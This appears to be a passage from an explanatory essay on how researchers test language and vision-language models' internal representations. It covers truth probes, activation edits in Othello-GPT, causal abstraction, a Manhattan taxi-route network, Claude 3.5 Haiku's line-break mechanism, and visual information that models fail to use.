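To separate truth from common belief, a tester needs statements that are widely believed but false. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, the methods trained without labels did poorly on the language model Chinchilla. They did better when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. The facts had not changed, so a probe that simply read the model's knowledge of them should not have depended on the prompt's wording.

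*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines falsehoods that people believed in a past era. One probe separates these falsehoods from statements that people of the time would have rejected, and its direction is almost at right angles to that of the truth probe. The model therefore distinguishes past belief from truth. But modern books describe many of these old beliefs as errors, so a probe that follows present-day opinion would also classify them as false. The paper warns that truth probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is.

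What is true can also differ from what the model takes to be true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probe readings helped predict whether a model would later retract an answer, but they did not always match whether the answer was correct. A probe like this would be useful for catching lies, but it would miss an outdated belief, as in the example of Poland's capital.

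### Answers that nobody can check

Each successful experiment used cases where someone knew that two possible explanations predicted different results. Negated statements separated truth from association, and Bob's questions separated truth from the model's output. A set of popular myths could separate truth from common opinion if experts have identified the myths. But no set of labels can separate truth from what the best-informed people would conclude, because those people supply the labels.

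Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this restricts the training data to statements with undisputed answers. For example, a researcher can't confidently label the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. A probe that detects whether a statement is "true and verifiable" would pass every test on the undisputed statements, but could reject a true statement because nobody can verify it.

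Testing on harder questions, as Mallen and colleagues did, is a reasonable substitute. If a probe trained on easy questions keeps working as the questions get harder, that is some evidence that it will also work on questions slightly harder than those tested. But their hard questions still had known answers, and a human simulator with enough knowledge would get those right too.

A probe may also give no sign that it is being used on cases where it is unreliable. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. They wanted methods to be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but no method reliably was. In the vault, a probe could therefore give a high score to "the diamond is on the pedestal" after an attack that nobody understands, and its record on 10,000 checked videos would not show whether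 that score was right.

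## Changing an internal state and watching the behaviour

A probe can read a fact from a model's activations even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers edit the activations that seem to encode the fact and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The same test works on an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. An engineer who only watches the strip learns that its shape follows the temperature. If she bends it by hand and the boiler starts, she also learns that the strip controls the heating. A disconnected strip would still bend in the cold, but bending it by hand would not start the boiler.

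### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello, in which one player has black discs and the other has white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of the disc on a given square.

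In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello games written as lists of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. They did not give it the rules or tell it which squares were next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the model had not memorised games, they trained another version without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

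Another version learned from about 112,000 championship games and chose illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time. It had far fewer examples, but the kind of game may also matter, because expert moves are more predictable than random ones and a network can do well on them with less knowledge of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that the championship network produces mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. The results below come from networks trained on random games.

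### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent error rate on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

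The next step was to edit the network's record of one disc, which should change the moves it predicts. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that row, and the move would be illegal unless it trapped white discs along another line.

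The researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one chosen square, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers still received information about the original game and partly undid the change. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

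Over 1,000 boards that can occur in real games, editing the internal state cut the average number of prediction errors, scored against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. Over another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are the best evidence, because the network can't have learned which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

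### A probe that works out the board itself

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell explains that she was not impressed at first because a non-linear probe may be too powerful. Othello-GPT's activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, with no representation of the board, and the probe, which the researchers had trained on real boards, might have learned to work out the board from that list.

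The result from the untrained network partly answers this objection, because the same kind of probe did badly there even though the activations also carry information about the moves. But training might have arranged the moves in a form that is easier to probe. The impossible boards are stronger evidence against the objection. No legal list of moves leads to them, so the edit can't have worked by swapping one legal list for another.

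Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes trained to distinguish black from white.

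Suppose a single activation is +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". On Black's turns, +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for disc colour gives the activation a fixed weight, so it can't reverse the meaning every turn. A non-linear probe can, by combining the activation with information about whose turn it is.

The edits became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations at each layer:

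x′ = x + αp,

where x is the original activations, p is the probe's direction for the desired state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner in this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02. The linear result changed Mitchell's mind, and she reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

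*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes' scores with those of predictions that ignore flips, such as assuming that every disc keeps its original colour. Only the improvement over these predictions shows that the activations record what flips do to the board. The paper concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the probes label discs "mine" and "yours".

It also gives results for positions after a pass, when a player has no legal move and the opponent plays twice in a row. The list of moves doesn't mark passes. Nanda and colleagues had found that some parts of the network attend only to alternate moves, which normally all belong to one player. After a pass, that pattern no longer matches the players. The network still chose a legal move in 98.67 per cent of such positions, compared with 99.94 per cent overall. This is a small natural separation test, though an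 imperfect one, because some moves are legal for both players.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a single-layer version of Othello-GPT chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations, but the network did not use that information to choose its moves. In a four-layer version, edits to the activations worked much as they did in the original Othello-GPT.

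### Many local rules

A person writing an Othello program would probably store the board and update it with one general rule for flipping discs. Othello-GPT seems to use a messier collection of very specific rules. Mitchell describes a study in which student researchers found neurons, single units in the network, that act on such rules. One neuron responds if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't check who owns B4 and C4, but other rules usually correct it.

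In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about the board. In layer 5, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons (R² above 0.7). Many of these neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

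They then switched off the neurons for one such line. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where that line made the move legal, but in only 8 per cent of those where a different line made it legal. The neurons therefore do much of what their rules describe, but other mechanisms must contribute too, since the move usually remained fairly probable.

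The network may also use a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network apparently uses the board alongside other methods, and a successful edit can't show how much it relies on those methods.

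Mitchell compares this collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' movements. The rules give accurate predictions but would not transfer to a 10-by-10 board, and they also leave some errors. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58.

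None of this counts against tracking, because a state can follow the board whether one rule or a thousand keep it up to date. But it does limit what people can conclude from calling the state a world model. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the edits establish a representation of the board that plays a role in predicting moves, and that the label "world model" adds nothing to this.

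### Matching a network to an algorithm

The Othello edits test whether a network uses a particular state. Researchers sometimes want to test a whole hypothesis about the steps by which it reaches an answer. Geiger and colleagues define this kind of match as causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a mapping τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, and another mapping ω translates edits to the network into changes to those variables, so that

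τ(network after edit i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

for every edit i that ω covers.

For example, their small hand-built network answers "yes" if its two pairs of inputs both match or both differ. Two of its first-layer activations are both 0 only if x₁ = x₂. One hypothesis is that these activations store whether x₁ and x₂ match. Another is that they store x₁ itself, which later layers compare with x₂. Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so we can't tell them apart from the network's ordinary behaviour.

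An interchange intervention can. The tester runs the network on one input, called the source, and copies the two activations into a run on another input, called the base. Suppose the base is 0, 0, 1, 1, for which the answer is "yes". The table shows what happens for each possible first pair in the source.

| x₁, x₂ in the source | Network's answer after the swap | Prediction if the activations store whether x₁ = x₂ | Prediction if they store x₁ |
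| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | no | no | no |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | no |

When the source is 1, 1, its pair matches, so its two activations are 0, as in the base, and copying them changes nothing. If the activations had stored x₁, copying them would have changed the base's first pair from 0, 0 to 1, 0, and the answer would have become "no".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Here it is 100 per cent for the first hypothesis and 50 per cent for the rival, which is no better than chance.

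Trained networks usually spread a variable over many activations rather than keeping it in just two, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between the two runs, then apply the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that as many swaps as possible give the algorithm's answer. Geiger found that a rotation was enough for a network that had learned a similar matching task.

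### When every algorithm fits

Mitchell worried that a powerful probe might itself perform the computation credited to the network. A powerful alignment map raises the same problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, if the alignment map φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

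The network must have room for the algorithm's steps, and in each layer, some setting of the activations must produce each possible answer. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences and digital images are. Different inputs must also produce different activations at every layer. The hand-built network violates this last condition because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same activations in its first layer, so no choice of φ at that layer could make the rival hypothesis work. Large networks lose much less information, and Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the condition if their activations are exact numbers.

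In the proof, each input has its own activations, so a sufficiently complicated φ can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's variables for it, and store each variable in a separate coordinate. Spare coordinates store everything else. After the tester swaps a variable, the new coordinates contain enough information to determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse of φ then selects activations that will make the remaining layers produce that answer, so the algorithm runs inside φ and the network only has to pass on the result.

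Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They gave Pythia language models sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stop after "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible, non-linear φ, models with random starting weights reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task at all. Interchange-intervention accuracy far above the network's own accuracy on the task suggests that the answers come from φ.

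### Restricting the mapping

An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which can't do much computation. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex mapping was nearly perfect from the start of training. But Sutter and colleagues found that even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network.

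Networks also may not store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though they know of no such case for a causal variable in a pre-trained large language model. A researcher studying the Othello network who used only linear probes and looked only for black and white would have wrongly concluded that it had no good record of the board.

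One could instead allow complex mappings but penalise their complexity. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler mappings became good enough, which suggests that the model was doing more of the computation itself. But it is hard to say how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Researchers who used control tasks to catch probes that memorise faced the same problem and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled it.

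Geiger and colleagues prefer to ask whether the match between a network and an algorithm helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very strange mapping, but say this doesn't always explain much. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task.

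Sutter and colleagues' results support this test. Their theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When they trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. But φ generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

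The linear edits to Othello-GPT do well by these standards. They use a linear mapping, and they worked in games that the researchers had not used to train the probes. Nanda and colleagues also trained their vectors only to decode the board state, so the training gave no information about which moves would count as a success. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, trains φ directly on the answers that the network should give after a swap.

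### Edits that work through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a linear edit can mislead, because it can produce the expected effect by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose a network is meant to repeat a number x, and has three activations: a = x, b = 0 and c = x. Its output is 2b + c. Later layers ignore a, and b would affect the output if it changed but is always 0, so only c carries x to the output.

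A researcher suspects that the network represents the number along the direction in which a and b increase equally. She runs the network on 2 and wants to change the number to 6. Since a + b is 2 for an input of 2 and 6 for an input of 6, she adds 2 to both a and b. Now a = 4, b = 2 and c is still 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6.

The edit works perfectly, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses this direction to store the number. One half of the direction, a, has no effect on the output, and the other half, b, never changes in normal operation. She could discover this by editing a and b separately and checking whether b varies in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues do not reject such edits in general, but argue that researchers need further evidence before concluding that the network itself uses the edited direction.

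There is some evidence of this kind for Othello. Nanda and colleagues calculated the vector that parts of the first layer add to the activations after a move to a given square. This vector points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average similarity of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite. The network therefore changes its activations along that direction in ordinary games.

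A vector can also edit an internal state without closely matching the direction the network itself uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks that learned several versions of Othello. Vectors for the classic game could edit the network's internal board in one variant about as well as that variant's own vectors, although the two sets were only moderately similar.

### Does a consistent response presuppose a world model?

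Richens and colleagues raise a more general objection, warning that the reasoning can be circular. An edit counts as a success if the agent then acts sensibly for the altered world, for example by choosing legal moves on the altered board. But Richens and Everitt proved that only an agent with a causal world model can stay competent under enough changes to its environment. An argument that assumes the agent will respond competently to the edits therefore practically assumes that it has a world model, and so can't prove that it has one.

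This criticism is fair to anyone who assumes the consistency or trains a mapping until the edits look consistent. It is much weaker against the Othello experiments, because they measured the consistency. The average number of errors could have stayed near 2.7 after the edits, and the single-layer network shows that a board can be readable without affecting the moves. A failed edit would be harder to interpret, because the agent might plan badly or the edit might have damaged something else.

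### Where the state comes from

An edit bypasses whatever normally produces a state, so it can show that the state controls behaviour without showing where the state came from. If someone could change the number remembered by the caller who recites the seasonal average from 24 to 9, he would announce that it was 9 degrees. This would prove that his report depends on the remembered number, but that number would normally come from decades of past Julys and not from this afternoon, so he would pass the use test and still be a mimic. If a researcher edits a vision-language model's record of a dog's legs from four to five and the model answers "five", she learns that the record controls the answer, but not whether the original "four" came from the photograph or from what the model had learned about dogs.

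To test how the input produces an internal state, a researcher has to change the input and follow the effects forward. Nanda and colleagues did this for one square of the Othello board, A4. They took 4,569 partial games that included a move to A4, replaced that move with another while keeping each game legal, and measured how the output of each attention head in the first layer changed. (Attention heads carry information from one position in the list of moves to another.) Several heads changed the probe's estimate that A4 was empty, some only when the player whose turn it was had made the move, and others only when the opponent had. So the record of which squares are empty comes from the moves in the list. The colours of the discs are harder to trace because they depend on many overlapping local rules, and the decision trees that Singh and colleagues found describe only part of the process.

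## Tracing a whole mechanism from input to output

Researchers can apply all four tests to an internal state if they edit it, vary the input that produces it and work out the steps in between. One of the fullest attempts involves a network that gives taxi directions in Manhattan. Two groups studied it, one through its behaviour and the other through its activations, and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

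### Legal turns and impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of moves such as N, NW and E. The transformers never received a map. One learned from the shortest routes between intersections, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic varied, and a third from random walks through the streets.

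All three networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they rated most likely were legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of intersections were valid from start to finish. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases.

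But legal moves can be easy to produce. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. Every column is a legal choice until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test that checks one move at a time will rarely show whether a network can tell them apart.

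They therefore tested longer sequences. In one test, they took two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. Any directions legal after one route are also legal after the other, so a network with a good map should accept the same continuations for both. A perfect map would score 1, but the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. In a second test, a network had to find the directions that were legal from one position but not from another. The random-walk network was almost perfect, and the other two did poorly.

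Next, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The result included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether random errors could explain this, they corrupted valid routes at the network's error rate. The map from the corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan than the network's map did.

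Detours also reduced the share of valid routes. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the random-walk network's moves with other legal ones, the share fell from 99 to 74 per cent. It fell to 51 per cent when they always chose the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The shortest-route network was far more fragile. Replacing 1 per cent of its moves at random reduced its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent.

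### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and concluded that it contains a highly faithful map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when the taxi was there, over many rides, then subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave every intersection its own feature direction, or code. On new rides, the codes identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

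To test whether the network uses these codes, the researchers edited the code for the taxi's location while leaving the taxi where it was. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. The researchers subtract the code for that intersection and add the code for the one a block west of the destination. If the network uses the code, it should now choose east, even though that move would miss the destination from the taxi's real position. This worked in 93.0 per cent of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0 per cent for edits that used random intersections and none without an edit. The researchers chose the strength of the edit on those same scenes, which may slightly inflate the result. In the full set of 24,877 scenes, the edit succeeded more than half the time for 94.0 per cent of the intersections they could test.

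A map must also represent which intersections the streets connect. To test for this, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's code, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection's code grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network therefore encodes most of the connections, though less clearly than the intersections. Together with the edits, these results provide the kind of evidence that structural accounts of representation require, because the relations among the codes match the streets and the network's moves depend on the codes.

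The researchers also traced how the network computes the taxi's position. It keeps a running estimate, which it updates from its records of the last several positions, rather than adding up all the moves since the start at every turn. Erasing those records made the current position harder to read, while erasing the activations for the earlier moves did not.

To reach a destination, the network also uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in activation space that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its goal. They could read this bearing with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi headed that way over the next 12 moves. When they removed it, the network rarely reached distant goals but still made legal turns, so a test that only checked whether turns were legal would not detect the damage.

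### How overlapping codes cause illegal turns

The network has 1,600 activations at each layer and about 4,500 intersections to encode, so it can't represent every intersection with a direction at right angles to all the others. The directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages only 48 degrees.

To see why this causes errors, suppose the code for intersection A is (1, 0) and the code for B is (0.6, 0.8). We find how strongly the activations indicate an intersection by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the intersection's code and adding the results. The taxi is at A, and the noise adds 4 to the second activation.

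| Strength of the signal for A | Noise | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | (10, 0) | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | (10, 4) | 10 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 4 | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |

In the last row, the network behaves as if the taxi were at B. If the codes were at right angles, with B at (0, 1), the same activations would give readings of 6 and 4, and there would be no mistake. Strengthening the signal or removing the noise would also prevent the mistake.

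Beckmann and colleagues found that the noise grows as the ride gets longer, and that the real signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of a test like the one used to reconstruct the map. In that test, the start and the goal were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

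Most of these errors don't make the next move illegal, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. If A and B both allow only north and east, a network that confuses them will still make a legal turn, and its records of earlier positions can then help it recover. The inductive bias probe had detected a similar grouping by legal moves in other networks, where it suggested that they had missed the true state. Here the network also has codes for individual intersections.

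Illegal turns occurred when the signal was weaker or the noise stronger. In about a quarter of cases, a wrong intersection with different legal turns became the most active. In another quarter, the right intersection was still the most active, but wrong ones also influenced the move. Removing the noise in those cases cut the probability of an illegal turn by 90 per cent. In 29 per cent, the signal was so weak that the most active intersection had almost nothing in common with the real one. Most of the rest came late in rides that were still far from the goal, after the network had started to favour stopping.

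The same account explains the low score for routes that end at the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146 pairs, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. The errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers lengthened the continuations by moving the goal further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network had almost always started the continuations from the right place.

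Finally, they tried to repair the model by adding the code for the taxi's true intersection to the activations after every move. The share of routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on rides with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This isn't a practical fix, because it requires already knowing where the taxi is, but it shows that the later layers can make good use of a clear position signal. Rides with detours still failed 28.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that losing the position is only part of the problem there. Before the repair, about a tenth of rides with detours had failed without any illegal move, presumably because the taxi never reached its goal.

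### One network and two verdicts

The two studies are compatible. Vafa and colleagues define a world model by behaviour, so a network has recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the legal routes. The random-walk network fails by that standard, and the failure would matter to a passenger. But bad routes can come from a bad map or from a good map combined with unreliable tracking of position. Their control with corrupted routes rules out errors scattered at random, but not position errors that become more common under particular conditions, as the activations showed.

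Later training results support this explanation. A random-walk network with the same number of layers but far fewer activations per layer had equally readable intersections and lost its position about a third as often. It completed 96.7 per cent of ordinary test routes without an illegal move and succeeded on 77.5 per cent of rides with detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found that depth helped much more than width on this task. It changed the pairs of intersections in the evaluation so that they did not require longer planning than the training routes, because a planning failure could otherwise look like an incoherent map.

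The network trained on shortest routes had a much poorer record of its position. Only 12.7 per cent of intersections were readable with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and edits to its position worked reliably for only 14.9 per cent. It never succeeded in the detour test used by Beckmann and colleagues. It had fewer weights than the random-walk network, but a network of the same size as the random-walk one, trained on routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, reached only 17.1 per cent. Both this network and the smaller one had a working goal compass. A passenger judging by ordinary rides would prefer either of them to the random-walk network, which reproduces the wandering of its training routes.

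The figure of 12.7 per cent is not directly comparable with the result of the earlier probe, which identified this network's current intersection in 91 per cent of cases. The 12.7 per cent is the share of intersections that passed the 90 per cent threshold, while the 91 per cent is a share of moments during rides, so busy intersections count many times. The researchers also read the positions with different methods, so the low figure may partly reflect a weaker method for this network.

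Vafa and colleagues also applied their behavioural tests to large language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 on this test, where a perfect model would score 1. The taxi case is a reason not to conclude from this score that GPT-4 had no internal record of the seats.

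### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

The taxi network was a research model built for one task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces the mechanism that a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses to predict line breaks. Many emails, programs and court rulings have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. It receives the text only as a series of tokens, without their lengths or any marker for the margin.

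In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the element were number 50, the next word would be "tin", which would need only 5 characters and fit on the current line.

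When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly by the third line. To find out how, they used a second network to break the model's activations down into millions of simpler patterns, called features. They then calculated which features strengthened or weakened others, and found that the model predicts line breaks in four steps.

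1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each starts from the number of tokens multiplied by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The five main heads in the first layer predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers together reach 0.97.
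2. At each line break, the model records the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Other heads compare the current count with that width and respond when the end of the line is near. A single head would respond in much the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so several work together, each most sensitive at a different distance.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and favour a line break if the word is too long.

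The model stores the character count along a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. A linear probe can read the count with an R² of 0.985, but this result is misleading about how the model stores it, because it might suggest a single straight direction. The curve allows a head to compare the count with the width. The head can rotate the curve so that a count of, say, 45 lines up with a width of 50, and then respond when the two match. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only stretch or shift them, and multiplying them would give a result that simply grew with the count.

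Edits confirmed that the model uses these states. Removing the six dimensions greatly worsened its predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing the count of 42 with other values changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum", and editing the number of characters remaining had similar results.

### An illusion predicted from the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues then used what they had learned to mislead the model. They noticed that, in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" where they would normally attend to the previous line break. Records of changes to code use "@@" as a separator, and in such a record it can make sense to start counting there. If the model measures lines with these heads, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the measurement.

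When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the lines, the attention heads split their attention between it and the line break. This disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. The researchers compare the effect to drawings in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is.

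The error is evidence for the route test. Suppose someone holds a candle under the caller's thermometer, and the caller reports 40 degrees when it is actually 24. The wrong report shows that his number comes from the thermometer, because the candle would have no effect if he were reciting the seasonal average. Similarly, we would not expect a model that broke lines only after a typical number of words to respond to "@@".

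An error alone would be weaker evidence, since strange characters could disrupt a model in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely prediction. The few with a large effect were mostly programming symbols, such as ">>" and "}}", and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect. This is a correlation, and they had predicted only the effect of "@@" from the mechanism. But they also found the illusion when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, so it doesn't depend on the line-breaking task.

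Familiar illusions are much less useful for this purpose. Many vision-language models can correctly answer that the two lines in a famous drawing are equal, but they could have learned this from text. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer even after the picture is changed to make that answer wrong.

### Visual information that the language model does not use

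Tracing a mechanism can also reveal where information stops. In a typical vision-language model, a small connecting component passes the vision encoder's activations to the language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares what the encoder's activations contain with what the whole model answers. In one task, the model is given a photograph with one dot on it and a second photograph of the same scene with four, and has to say which of the four marks the same point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its activations at the first dot with those at each of the four and chose the closest match.

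The table gives the results for an encoder called DINOv2, whose weights were the same in both tests.

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model with a blank image | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the same point in two photographs | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Find the same part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
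| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |

On the first task, the encoder had the information needed to match the points, and so did the later layers. Fu and colleagues could still match the points from activations inside the language model. But the model's answers with the image were distributed much like its answers without one, so the activations passed the covariation and route tests but failed the use test. Someone who tested only the whole model would wrongly conclude that it can't see the points well enough to match them.

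The comparison favours the encoder somewhat, because the researchers chose which activations to compare and how, while the whole model must infer this from the question. But training a few extra inputs to specify the task brought only small improvements, and fine-tuning the language model usually helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connecting component. This suggests that the language model had not learned to use the information for such tasks.

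The gap persists in newer models, and much of it seems to come from their reliance on names. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, asked models to match shapes in two pictures. Qwen3-VL 8B matched common shapes such as stars and circles 99.7 per cent of the time. It matched random squiggles only 57.1 per cent of the time, although the researchers could match 86.1 per cent by comparing the activations in its best layer. When they asked it to reason in words, its accuracy on squiggles fell to 37.7 per cent. The model seems to turn each shape into a word and compare the words, which works for a star but leads to invented descriptions of a squiggle.

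Accuracy rose when Shahgir and colleagues taught models arbitrary names for the new shapes, and it rose further when they trained models on the matching task itself. The activations of the models trained on matching were less closely tied to distinct words, which suggests that these models had learned to compare the shapes directly. The failure was therefore a habit that training could change. The same habit may help explain the errors about five-legged dogs.

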